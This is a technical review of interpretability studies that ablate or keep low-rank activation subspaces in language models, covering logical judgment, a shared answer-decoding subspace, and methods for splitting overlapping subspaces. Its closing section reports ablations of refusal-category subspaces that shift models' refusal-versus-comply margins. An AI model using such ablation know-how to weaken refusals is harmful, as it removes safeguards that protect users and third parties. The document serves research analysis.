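Each problem consists of a rule, a fact and a conclusion. From the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", we can build four arguments:

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
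| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

The two invalid forms fail because the rule allows pink desks that are not cool. To tell valid arguments from invalid ones, a model has to combine which half of the rule the fact concerns with whether the fact affirms or denies that half. Neither piece of information is useful alone, since only half of the affirming arguments and half of the denying arguments are valid.

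The word "not" could still reveal the answer if it always marked a denial, so half of the rules have a negated second clause. With the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is not pink", the fact "The desk is pink" is a denial without containing "not", and it validly implies that the desk is not cool.

Kean and Boix-Adsera crossed these eight forms with 14 ways of phrasing the rule, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, English words and pronounceable nonwords. They removed 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, which left 10,720, half of them valid. The models ran in non-thinking mode, so they had to answer immediately after the prompt, with 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.

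Each of the three test sets has 256 items. The first uses new content in phrasings used in the search. The second uses three phrasings not used in the search, such as "The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts". The third uses nonwords, so real-world plausibility cannot help.

### Two dimensions out of 4,096

Two dimensions at layer 22 of 36 were enough for Qwen3-8B to judge logical arguments, and one dimension at layer 21 of 48 was enough for Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97 when the models were intact. It was 0.99, 0.96 and 0.96 with only the subspace kept, and fell to about chance (0.51, 0.50 and 0.51) with the subspace removed.

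The control tasks draw on other abilities. In one, the model sees a list of nouns and must pick which of two words was in it. In another, a written version of the Stroop test, the model is given a colour word and the ink it is printed in, and must name the ink. The controls also include one-digit multiplication and general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU, cut down to two options. Ablation largely preserved accuracy on all of these tasks. Retention reduced it to chance or below. Accuracy can fall below chance because any reply outside the permitted labels counts as wrong.

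A forced-choice test might not reveal broader damage, so Kean and Boix-Adsera also had the models continue a passage from Wikipedia and compared their predictions, token by token, with those of the intact model. Ablation hardly changed the predictions, but retention changed them a lot. A model can therefore lose its ability to judge these arguments and still predict ordinary text much as before.

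Retention ruins performance on the controls, but so would keeping almost any two dimensions out of 4,096, so this is weak evidence about logic in particular. Ablation is more informative. By the k/d rule, two random directions would hold about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, and removing them would probably hurt nothing, so the drop to chance on logic needs an explanation.

Kean and Boix-Adsera do not describe a comparison with random subspaces, but that would be a weak test. A better comparison would be a subspace fitted in the same way to another task, such as word recall. If removing that subspace destroyed word recall and left logical judgment intact, each task would have its own small subspace. So far, the evidence shows a double dissociation only between two dimensions and the other 4,094.

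The general-knowledge score could also fail to reflect some damage, because it is a plain average over 59 sources, only three of which test logic. If accuracy on those three fell from 80% to chance, the average would drop by only about 1.5 points. Another control, a pattern-completion test modelled on Raven's matrices, is uninformative for Qwen because the intact model scores 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

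### Why the required rank falls with depth

In both models, the rank needed to preserve logic falls sharply from the early layers to the middle ones, as we should expect if the model works out its verdict gradually. An early layer holds the words of the argument at separate tokens. Later layers need to distinguish "pink" from "cool" to match the fact to the correct half of the rule, and likewise for every other set of content. One or two numbers per token are unlikely to be enough for that. Once the model has matched the fact to the rule, later layers need much less information, and once it has reached a verdict, they need only a single number.

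Results from linear probes are consistent with this account. Across the middle layers, the probes become better at decoding which half of the rule the fact concerns, whether the fact affirms or denies that half, and whether the argument is valid. Their accuracy is nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma.

Probes meant to detect reasoning can instead detect the format of a problem. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that apparent "reasoning modes" in hidden states reflected task format, and that steering along the direction between them did no better than steering along random directions (p = 0.286). Format does not explain the results here, because every phrasing occurs equally often with valid and invalid arguments.

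Some of the fall in rank may come from the search, which stalled in Qwen's earlier layers. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma has no comparable coordinate and shows the same trend.

### The digits 1 and 2

A subspace that encoded only the choice between "1" and "2" would also be necessary and sufficient for this task, so most of the control tasks use the same two digits.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show what can happen without such controls. They studied a small Llama model that never classified a contradiction correctly. For example, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice when given the premise that Alice is married to Bob. They computed the average difference between activations on successes and failures and added this vector at a late layer. Accuracy rose from zero to 100% when they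 added it only on contradiction problems. But when they added it on problems where the right answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had pushed the output towards the word "contradiction". Testing on trivia questions would not have exposed this, because their answers never include that word.

Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace passes this test in the middle layers. Removing it at layer 22 of Qwen largely preserves performance on general-knowledge questions, even when the reply must be 1 or 2, so the subspace is not a general mechanism for outputting digits.

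Switching the labels to A and B showed that the subspace is an output channel by Qwen's last tested layer. Accuracy with the labels 1 and 2 was zero, which suggests that the model had stopped replying with either digit, since guessing between them would be right half the time. In Gemma's last tested layer, accuracy fell with both sets of labels, and the difference between them was smaller than in Qwen. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma's output channel may be more abstract.

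Between these two depths, other tasks begin to share the subspace. In Qwen, keeping only the rank-2 logic subspace starts to preserve performance at layer 26 on telling English sentences from strings of nonsense words, and at layer 30 on word recall.

Studies of multiple-choice questions find a similar order. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B and a smaller Llama model. In the middle layers, the probes could decode the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but they could decode the letter to output only later, near the point of answering. When the researchers reassigned the letters and left the options in place, the early signal followed the option and the late one followed the letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, trace the selection of an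 answer to between one and three middle layers. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, some of the models they tested first favoured A, B, C or D and switched to the given labels at a late layer.

The closest parallel is the work of Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, because the judgements they study include whether one statement follows from another. They fitted a linear readout to activations under an ordinary yes-or-no question, then applied it to the same items under altered instructions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one. On questions about whether an answer was correct, the score halfway through the network was about 0.78, both when "yes" meant correct and when "no" did. At nine tenths of the depth, it was 0.81 under the original instruction and 0.65 when "no"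 meant correct.

For entailment, negating the question lowered the final-layer readout's score to 0.504, about chance. When Jang and colleagues removed a few directions that vary with the instruction from the readout, the score rose to 0.827. The final layer therefore still contained the judgement, mixed with information about how to express it.

Layer 22 is 61% of the way through Qwen3-8B. Jang and colleagues found that the altered instructions began to disturb the readout between half and three quarters of the depth, so the logic subspace could come before or after that point. They did not test Qwen3-8B, which makes the comparison even less certain.

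Kean and Boix-Adsera varied the labels only for general-knowledge questions, not for the logic task. Every argument came with the same instruction, so "valid" and "answer 1" always went together. Retention gives some reason to worry that the subspace holds the answer digit rather than a judgement about the argument. It erases everything except what passes through the kept directions, including the instruction, and the model still produces the right digit. The later layers must therefore be able to turn a position in the subspace into "1" or "2" with almost no other information about what the digits mean. We could be much more confident that the subspace holds a judgement about the argument if ablation also reduced accuracy to chance when 2 meant valid, or when the labels were A and B.

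### Multi-step deduction

One control, PrOntoQA, does not fit the pattern, because both interventions harm performance on it. Its problems list statements about invented categories and require a conclusion that takes up to three steps to reach. For example, if Hannah is a blint and all blints are snicks, is Hannah a snick? Kean and Boix-Adsera plot the task separately and do not explain the result.

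In an earlier version of this test, a model could get every question right by answering "true" whenever the queried word appeared in the premises. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version. On the repaired version, Qwen scored 73.6% and Gemma scored 98.9%. Qwen's accuracy can therefore fall only about 24 points before it reaches chance.

The damage from ablation makes sense if the subspace serves deduction more widely. Some of the false conclusions in PrOntoQA rest on the same fallacy as affirming the consequent, so the two tasks probably have something in common. On this reading, the subspace is specific to a family of tasks, and PrOntoQA belongs with the logic problems rather than the controls. The damage from retention would then show that one or two numbers per token are too few for a chain of inferences, perhaps because the model still needs to track several categories at that depth.

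But PrOntoQA also resembles the logic task in that the model must assess a claim and reply 1 if it holds and 2 if it does not. In the tasks that ablation reportedly does not impair, the model chooses between two options or gives a number. The subspace might therefore represent a general judgement that a claim holds, whether or not the model reached it by deduction.

Evidence from other experiments makes this a real possibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports experiments on ten models, including Qwen3-8B. In late layers, adding or subtracting one direction flipped nearly all of a model's judgements of whether a syllogism was valid. Another direction did the same for judgements of whether a statement was true in the real world. In the two models examined most closely, these two directions had a cosine similarity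 of 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. The truth direction could also flip judgements of validity, and the validity direction could flip judgements of truth.

Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of valid syllogisms with true conclusions but only 70% of those with false conclusions. Across models and prompts, a larger overlap was associated with a stronger bias of this kind.

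The nonword arguments show that the subspace works when a conclusion has no real-world truth value, but they can't show that it is insensitive to truth when a conclusion has one. A better test would be a set of plain statements such as "Snow is black", answered with 1 for true and 2 for false. If the model still answered these correctly with the subspace removed, the case that the subspace is specific to deduction would be much stronger.

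### Machinery or verdict

Two findings support the word "machinery". The same directions work for phrasings and vocabulary that were not used to find them, so they are not tied to particular words. And in Gemma, a two-dimensional subspace at about the same depth groups the arguments by their logical form, whereas a subspace that encoded only the verdict would group them as valid or invalid. Gemma's later layers may still have to turn the form into a verdict, which would also explain why one dimension is enough at layer 21 although probes reach near-perfect accuracy only by layer 24. The arrangement in Qwen is simpler, with a straight line separating the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

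However, a subspace only stores values, one number per token for each dimension. The attention heads and MLPs before and after the layer in question compute whether a fact affirms the right half of a rule.

The same result could arise for any yes-or-no question. Suppose a model is asked whether a product is even, and by layer 20 its activations encode the answer along one direction. Keeping only that direction would preserve the model's answers, and removing it would reduce them to guesses. The search would then find a minimal subspace of rank 1 for judging evenness, even though all the arithmetic happened in earlier layers. A small sufficient subspace therefore shows that the model has compressed the information it needs by that depth, but not where or how it computed that information.

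Other studies find that logical reasoning is spread across many layers. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also examined Qwen3-8B. Their prompts state that A is true and B is false, define a formula, and ask for its value. At each layer, they replaced the attention and MLP outputs for one part of the prompt with an average. Replacing the outputs for the facts did the most damage in early layers, for the formula in middle layers, and for the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts.

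Chen and colleagues also identified attention heads that attend to the earlier words "True" and "False". Disabling these heads lowered accuracy in the Qwen models far more than disabling heads with no assigned role. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024), an earlier circuit study of chains of implications, also found heads with specialized roles, as did *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), a circuit study of syllogisms.

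Layer 22 is near the end of what Chen and colleagues count as the middle stage, layers 14 to 23. Evaluating formulas is a different task from judging conditional arguments, so the stages may not line up exactly. Still, a subspace at that depth probably receives the results of a lot of earlier processing.

Patching could distinguish between these possibilities. If we replaced the subspace component of an invalid argument with that of a valid one and the answer flipped from 2 to 1, the subspace would encode the verdict or something from which the later layers derive it. To test whether it also encodes the logical form in a way the later layers use, we could swap the components of a modus ponens and a modus tollens, which are both valid, and check whether anything changes in those layers. Kean and Boix-Adsera report only ablation and retention. Elsewhere in the paper they describe their finding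 as a "representation required to preserve logical function", which fits the evidence better than "machinery" does.

### Subtracting what tasks have in common

Because the late-layer subspaces are not specific to logic, Kean and Boix-Adsera propose finding minimal subspaces for many tasks, identifying their common core and subtracting it from the logic subspace. They hope that removing the remainder would harm only logic, at every layer, but they have not yet tried this. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, instead keep what is common to reasoning in ordinary language and the same reasoning in symbols.

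Subtraction is easy to define when subspaces share a direction exactly, but two-dimensional subspaces in a space of 4,096 dimensions will almost never do so, even when the tasks rely on related information. A researcher would have to decide how close two directions must be to count as shared, and removing a direction partly aligned with the logic subspace also removes part of the logic signal. At higher ranks, several different subspaces may be sufficient for the same task, so what two tasks appear to share could depend on which subspaces the search found.

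The last layers may contain no logic-specific subspace. If they represent Qwen's verdict only as a choice between two digits, subtracting the digit channel would remove everything the logic task depends on.

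## A subspace that many tasks use when a model produces its answer

Kean and Boix-Adsera propose subtracting a common core from the logic subspace, which requires first finding what tasks have in common. DecodeShare, Shao and colleagues' method for finding this, collects activations from several tasks while a model writes its answers, keeps the directions along which the activations vary in every task, and tests whether removing those directions harms performance. Removing them greatly reduces performance, to the level of guessing on several benchmarks. It is much less clear what information the directions carry.

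### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decoding (*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems*, 2025). In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its reply. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as the next input. Attention needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, so the model caches these to avoid recomputing them.

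Prefill and decoding run the same computation. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything, and the models produced exactly the same tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation does not depend on what comes after it. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) makes the same argument. Any difference between prefill and decoding activations must therefore come from which tokens the model is processing and their positions in the text.

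Shao and colleagues intervene only during decoding, at one layer, on the token the model is currently processing. They leave the prompt's cached keys and values intact, so later layers can still attend to the question. If accuracy falls anyway, the intervention has removed something from the current token's activation that the model needs in order to use that information.

### Directions that vary in every task

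The procedure for one layer has six steps:

1. Run 128 prompts from each task and record the activation at every decoding step.
2. Subtract each task's average activation from that task's activations.
3. Take the same number of activations from each task and pool them.
4. Run PCA on the pool and keep enough components to cover 95% of the variance.
5. For each task, calculate what share of its variance within these components lies along each one.
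6. Keep a component if its share reaches a threshold, normally 0.1%, in every task.

Suppose PCA returns four directions and the threshold is 10%. The table gives each task's variance along each direction, with its share in brackets.

| Task | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16 (80%) | 3 (15%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (5%) |
| Trivia | 0.5 (5%) | 4 (40%) | 2.5 (25%) | 3 (30%) |
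| Reading | 0.5 (5%) | 3 (30%) | 4.5 (45%) | 2 (20%) |

Only direction 2 reaches 10% in all three tasks. Direction 1 has the most variance in the pool, but nearly all of it comes from arithmetic. If the rule required only two of the three tasks, directions 3 and 4 would also pass.

Subtracting the averages in step 2 removes the average differences between tasks, where a task vector would appear. The method therefore finds directions along which activations vary within a task, across prompts and tokens.

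At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with eight tasks, PCA kept 2,989 of the 4,096 dimensions, and 109 directions passed. Almost none passed when Shao and colleagues scrambled the data, so the overlap between tasks is not due to chance. The count depends on the threshold, however, with 2,353 directions passing at 0.01% and only one at 1%. It also depends on the choice of tasks. With 13 tasks, no direction in this model passed in all of them, though 35 passed in at least eight. In three other models of similar size, between 56 and 122 directions passed in all 13.

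### Removing the same amount of something else

The ablation replaces h with h − αQQᵀh, where the columns of Q are the shared directions and α = 1 is ordinary removal. These directions carry a lot of variance by construction, so a control matched only in rank is not enough. Shao and colleagues therefore built two controls that match the average squared length of the removed part, which they call its energy. Both use directions that had failed the sharing test. One uses the same number of directions with a larger α, and the other keeps α at 1 and adds directions until the energy matches.

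With α at 1, matching the energy of the shared directions took 1,843 unshared directions, nearly half of the whole space. Removing them all left accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, at 54.0%, slightly above the intact model's 51.7%. Removing the shared directions reduced it to 21.7%. The other control, which used an α above 1, reduced it to 47.8%, but this probably overstates the harm of removing unshared directions, because an α above 1 reverses a component instead of deleting it. The amount of energy removed therefore cannot by itself explain the damage from removing the shared directions.

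A model can answer as well as before after losing 1,843 directions. The intact cache probably explains much of this, because the current token can still get information from the prompt in later layers. Partly removing the shared directions also does little harm up to a point. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 50.2% with half of the component removed and 38.6% with three quarters removed.

### Accuracy falls to the level of guessing

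In the main comparison, Shao and colleagues estimated one subspace from decoding activations and another from the activation at the last token of each prompt, and cut both to 48 directions. They removed each subspace at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat during decoding. The scores are forced-choice accuracies, based on which answer the model assigns the highest probability rather than on the text it generates.

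| Task | Guessing | Intact | Decoding subspace removed | Prompt subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 53.3% | 23.1% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| StrategyQA | 50% | 49.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 69.1% | 52.7% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 51.2% | 27.2% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
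| QASC | 12.5% | 48.9% | 13.7% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| Mean change | | | −19.5 points | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |

Accuracy does not fall on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, because the intact model was already at the level of guessing. On the other six tasks, the ablated model's accuracy is within about three points of guessing. The size of each fall therefore mostly reflects the intact model's accuracy, and we can't use it to rank the tasks by how much they depend on the subspace.

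StrategyQA accuracy does fall when the model has to write out its answers. In one experiment, ablating 129 directions lowered it from 43.8% to 10.5%. A score that far below 50% on yes-or-no questions means most replies contained no usable answer. Across eight tasks, ablation cut the share of replies that ended properly from 90.8% to 45.3% and raised the average reply length from 92 to 144 tokens. Scores on written answers therefore reflect both bad decisions and broken output, so forced choice is a cleaner test of the model's decisions.

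A subspace estimated partly from CommonsenseQA might contain directions that matter mainly to CommonsenseQA. To check, Shao and colleagues re-estimated the subspace without the task being tested. Forced-choice accuracy still fell, but by much less, while the matched control stayed within about two points of the intact model. CommonsenseQA fell from 54.1% to 50.0% and QASC from 48.5% to 40.7%. Over the six tasks in both experiments, the average fall was about 7 points, compared with 20 in the table. Other settings may also differ between the two experiments, so including the tested task may not explain the whole gap. The smaller figure is still the better guide to how much accuracy would fall on a new task.

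### Whether the activations have to come from decoding

The table suggests that prompt activations yield the wrong subspace, which is one of Shao and colleagues' main claims. Larger models show the same contrast. In Llama-2-70B, removing the decoding subspace lowered average accuracy on four tasks from 77.0% to 42.2%, while removing the prompt subspace lowered it only to 75.8%.

In other results from the same paper, removing the prompt subspace does reduce accuracy. With 126 directions in each subspace, removing the prompt subspace cut accuracy from 55.6% to 20.4% on CommonsenseQA and from 53.1% to 23.0% on ARC-Challenge. Removing the decoding subspace did slightly less damage, leaving accuracy at 23.8% and 27.9%. With 16 directions, removing either subspace again did about equal harm on both tasks. Removing 126 decoding directions did far more harm on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with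 written answers, where it left accuracy at 0.3%, against 19.1% for the prompt subspace. It also did more harm on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages (50.8% against 62.6%). The paper does not resolve the conflict between these results and the main comparison, where removing the prompt subspace has no effect. A forced-choice answer starts right after the prompt, so perhaps its activations resemble those at the prompt's end, but BoolQ and the main comparison also use forced choice.

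The two estimates also use very different samples. Each prompt contributes one activation to the prompt subspace and about 18 to the decoding subspace. When Shao and colleagues used activations from a single decoding step, PCA needed 644 components, much closer to the 456 for prompts than to the 2,961 for all decoding steps. Sampling prompt activations at many positions would make the comparison fairer.

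The angles between the subspaces are also inconclusive. The decoding and prompt subspaces are 80 degrees apart on average, but two subspaces estimated from decoding alone are 57 to 71 degrees apart when the model picks the most probable token for one and samples tokens at random for the other.

### A readout of three dimensions and a core of 29

The late-layer logic subspace carried the choice between two digits, so the shared subspace might likewise only carry answer letters. Shao and colleagues tested this by splitting a 32-dimensional version of the shared subspace, at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, into a 3-dimensional readout and a 29-dimensional core. Removing all 32 dimensions lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%, and removing only the core lowered it to 27.3%. When only the readout was removed, accuracy was 44.9%.

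Probes detected digits, equation symbols and words typical of reasoning far better from the core than from the readout. For digits, average precision (which is 1 for a perfect detector) was 0.966 from the core and 0.132 from the readout. However, a probe on the core uses 29 numbers, while a probe on the readout uses only three. The ablations have the same imbalance, since ablating the readout removes only three of the 32 directions, and removing any three might do little harm. A fair control would remove random sets of three.

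Changing the form of the answer provides better evidence. Removing the same subspace lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the model chose between letters, 10.9 when the labels became "Option A", "Option B" and so on, and 7.8 when it chose between the full texts of the options. A channel for single letters could not explain the last result. The effect of removing the subspace at different times is also evidence against a switch that acts only at the final answer. On written GSM8K solutions, removing it during only the first, middle or last third of decoding reduced accuracy from 25.0% to 14.1%, 6.2% and 12.5% respectively.

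### Putting the component back

Shao and colleagues next took the questions that the intact model answered correctly but the ablated model got wrong. They reran the ablated model on these questions and put back the removed component, using its values from the intact run. They call this patchback and report the share of these answers it corrects.

Restoring the ablated component at every decoding step rescued every multiple-choice answer in all three models and at all three layers tested. This was expected, because ablation turns h into h − QQᵀh, and adding QQᵀh gives h again, so the patched model is the same as the intact model. The result confirms that the code works. One of the controls, patching outside the shared subspace, rescued nothing. If the control restored the original values there, this was also expected, because the ablation had never changed them.

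Restoring the component only at the first step is more informative. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this rescued 84% of the answers at layer 4, 86% at layer 10 and 65% at layer 24. In Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it rescued all of them at every layer. This uniformity suggests that these two models write the answer as a single token, in which case the first step is the only step and the rescue is again guaranteed.

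Random vectors with matched energy inside the shared subspace rescued 8% to 19% of the answers in Llama and 33% to 38% in Qwen. Some such rescues are luck, since any disturbance may happen to turn a wrong answer into the right one.

### Task content or a common operating state

On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, restoring Llama's original component for each question at layer 10 rescued 75.1% of the answers, and restoring one from a different question rescued 78.7%. In another AQuA experiment, components from other tasks did as well as the original ones (79% against 74% with one random seed, 81% against 79% with another).

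Shao and colleagues conclude that patching restores a shared channel and does not copy the answer, but their choice of replacement components leaves copying possible. The replacements come from questions that the intact model answered correctly, and Llama's accuracy on AQuA is between 18% and 27% across the experiments, where guessing gives 20%. A model that is guessing often favours one letter. If Llama mostly picks B, then B is the answer to most of the questions it gets right, and a component taken from one of them could carry the correct letter to the others. Using only replacements from questions with a different correct letter would rule this out.

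This problem affects evidence from written answers less. On maths and coding tasks, a component from another decoding step of the same example worked nearly as well as the correct one (36% versus 38% in Llama at layer 10, and 70% versus 75% in Qwen at layer 4). The part of the subspace that the model needs therefore seems to change little between tokens.

These results are more consistent with the subspace encoding an operating state common to many tasks than with it encoding task content. It may carry a signal to later layers, something like "produce an answer now", while the content of the answer comes from the cached prompt and the rest of the activation. A comparison of the words each direction favours at layer 28 of Llama also supports this. The shared directions align more with newlines, digits and answer phrases than unshared directions do, but not with words for sentiment. The probes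 on the core did find plenty of detail about individual tokens, but the model may not use all of it.

Near the output of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, the shared subspace seems to contain much more about the particular question than in earlier layers, quite possibly the answer itself. At layer 24 of Qwen's 28 layers, the original component rescued every AQuA answer, while a component from another question rescued only 24.6%. In Llama at layer 24, the figures were 57.6% and 36.4%. Falcon is an exception, since components from other questions rescued 92% at the same layer.

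### A constant that later layers expect

If a component from almost any example works, perhaps the average component would work too. In that case, the ablation may cause damage because it removes a constant, and the variation that DecodeShare was designed to find may matter much less.

The method makes this possible because it centres the activations when finding the directions but not when removing them. Suppose three activations measure 9, 10 and 11 along a shared direction. Centring changes them to −1, 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.67, and PCA takes only this variation into account. The ablation sets all three original values to zero, which removes an energy (mean square) of 100.67, of which 100 comes from the mean of 10. Later layers then receive a value far outside the range they normally see.

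*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) argues for replacing a direction with its mean instead of zero, because a component that is always large can act as a fixed bias, and zeroing it raises the loss even if it contains nothing about the input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence that real models have such components, in a handful of coordinates whose values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Setting these coordinates to zero badly damages a model, while setting them to their mean has almost no effect. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that the average direction of the residual stream in Phi-2 helps set how readily MLP units fire. But later layers replenish that direction after a local removal, so deleting it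 at a single layer, as DecodeShare would, may do limited harm.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the damage from deleting information from the damage from inserting a misleading value, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. They tested attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2-small on a task where the model must end a sentence with the right name. For the median component, using the best constant caused 11.1% of the increase in loss caused by using zero, and 33.0% of the increase caused by using the mean. Most of these components' apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing. The percentages may not hold for a subspace of the residual stream, but they show how large the effect can be.

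The energy-matched controls do not rule this out, because they match total energy, which combines the constant and the variation. The shared directions could contain a large constant while 1,843 other directions contain the same energy as variation that the model doesn't need at that token. In Llama-2-70B, only two directions pass the sharing test at layer 48, yet removing the shared subspace there lowers scores on four tasks by an average of 20.3 points. This is some further reason to suspect a constant, since a large one along either direction could produce that drop, although two dimensions could also hold a compact answer.

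Shao and colleagues do not report mean ablation, which would separate the two explanations by setting the component to its average during decoding. If accuracy stayed near the intact model's level, the subspace would mainly supply a constant. If it still fell to chance, the variation along these directions would matter, and the case for a shared decision channel would be much stronger.

### What a workspace should leave alone

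Shao and colleagues call their subspace a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose a sparse "J-space" as another general-purpose workspace, and distinguish the abilities it supports from routine processing that does not need it. By that standard, removing a workspace should impair some abilities and spare others that are just as common. DecodeShare's subspace has not passed such a test. Removing it disrupts even routine behavior such as ending a reply, which is more like damage to general infrastructure. Measuring how well the ablated model predicts ordinary prose, as Kean and Boix-Adsera did for the logic subspace, would show how far the damage extends beyond answering questions.

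## Splitting overlapping subspaces into shared and private parts

DecodeShare pools activations from several tasks and keeps the directions that carry enough of every task's variance. Often researchers already have a separate subspace for each task or category, as in Kean and Boix-Adsera's proposal, and need a rule for deciding which directions are shared. The usual rules start from the angles between the subspaces.

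### Principal angles

Two lines form one principal angle, and two planes form two. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the pair that formed the first. Repeating this search gives the remaining angles for higher-dimensional subspaces. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, the factors by which that matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its main axes.

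Let the first plane have the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let the second have the basis (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) and (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Then U₁ᵀU₂ has the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.36, 0.48). Its singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles between the planes are 0 and 53 degrees. The planes share the direction (1, 0, 0), even though no entry of the matrix is 1. The remaining directions, (0, 1, 0) in the first plane and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the second, are 53 degrees apart.

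Exact matches like this are rare in thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually report a degree of overlap, such as the average squared cosine. In the example, this is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.8, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also reports the overlap of 1,000 pairs of random subspaces as a baseline.

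### Where to draw the line

The shared part consists of the directions that match closely enough, and each subspace's private part is what remains after projecting the shared part out. If only exact matches count, the shared part in the example is (1, 0, 0), and the private parts are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8).

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair of directions as shared if their cosine is at least 0.5, so the angle between them can be up to 60 degrees and the 53-degree pair also counts. Because the two directions in that pair differ, the method adds them and rescales the sum to length 1, which gives (0, 0.894, 0.447). Projecting this out of (0, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0.2, −0.4), and projecting it out of (0, 0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, −0.2, 0.4). These lie on the same line, so the two planes now have identical "private" parts.

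This happens for any unit vectors p and q, because projecting out p + q leaves (p − q)/2 from p and (q − p)/2 from q, which differ only in sign. If every pair passes the threshold, the two private parts are therefore the same subspace.

Sharma and colleagues don't regard their split as canonical, because a shared direction may not lie in either original subspace. In the example, removing two shared directions from a plane leaves a line, when it should leave nothing.

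### Shared and private parts of refusal

Sharma and colleagues studied six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset has five categories of request that a model should refuse: harm, copyright, sexual content, deception and other breaches of policy. Each request appears under two instructions, one to be as helpful as possible and one to follow safety policies strictly. For each category, they subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under the other and used the top two principal components of the differences as the category's subspace. Before measuring overlap, they removed the two directions that best track the choice between refusing and complying, because most categories look alike when these are included.

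They measured an ablation's effect as the change in the model's margin, the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". A change of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of "REFUSE" against "COMPLY" by about 2.7.

| Model | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
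| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The category subspaces are therefore hardly specific. Their effects are 147 to 319 times those of random subspaces, but the random subspaces match them only in rank. A comparison with an unrelated ability would be more useful, because every category ends in a choice between the same two words. The ablated subspaces also still contained the directions tracking that choice, which probably explains much of the effect on other categories.

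Ablating the shared and private parts separately could show where the side effects come from. In Gemma, the subspaces for deception and sexual content have an overlap of 0.69, and both pairs of directions pass the threshold. Removing deception's private part changed margins by −1.14 and −1.13, and removing sexual content's private part changed them by −1.13 and −1.12. We should expect such similar results if the two private parts are the same subspace.

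For the same two categories in Llama, sexual content and deception, only one pair passes, so the private parts can differ. Removing the shared part changed the margins by 0.88 and 0.91. Removing the private part had about three times that effect for sexual content and about a third of it for deception.

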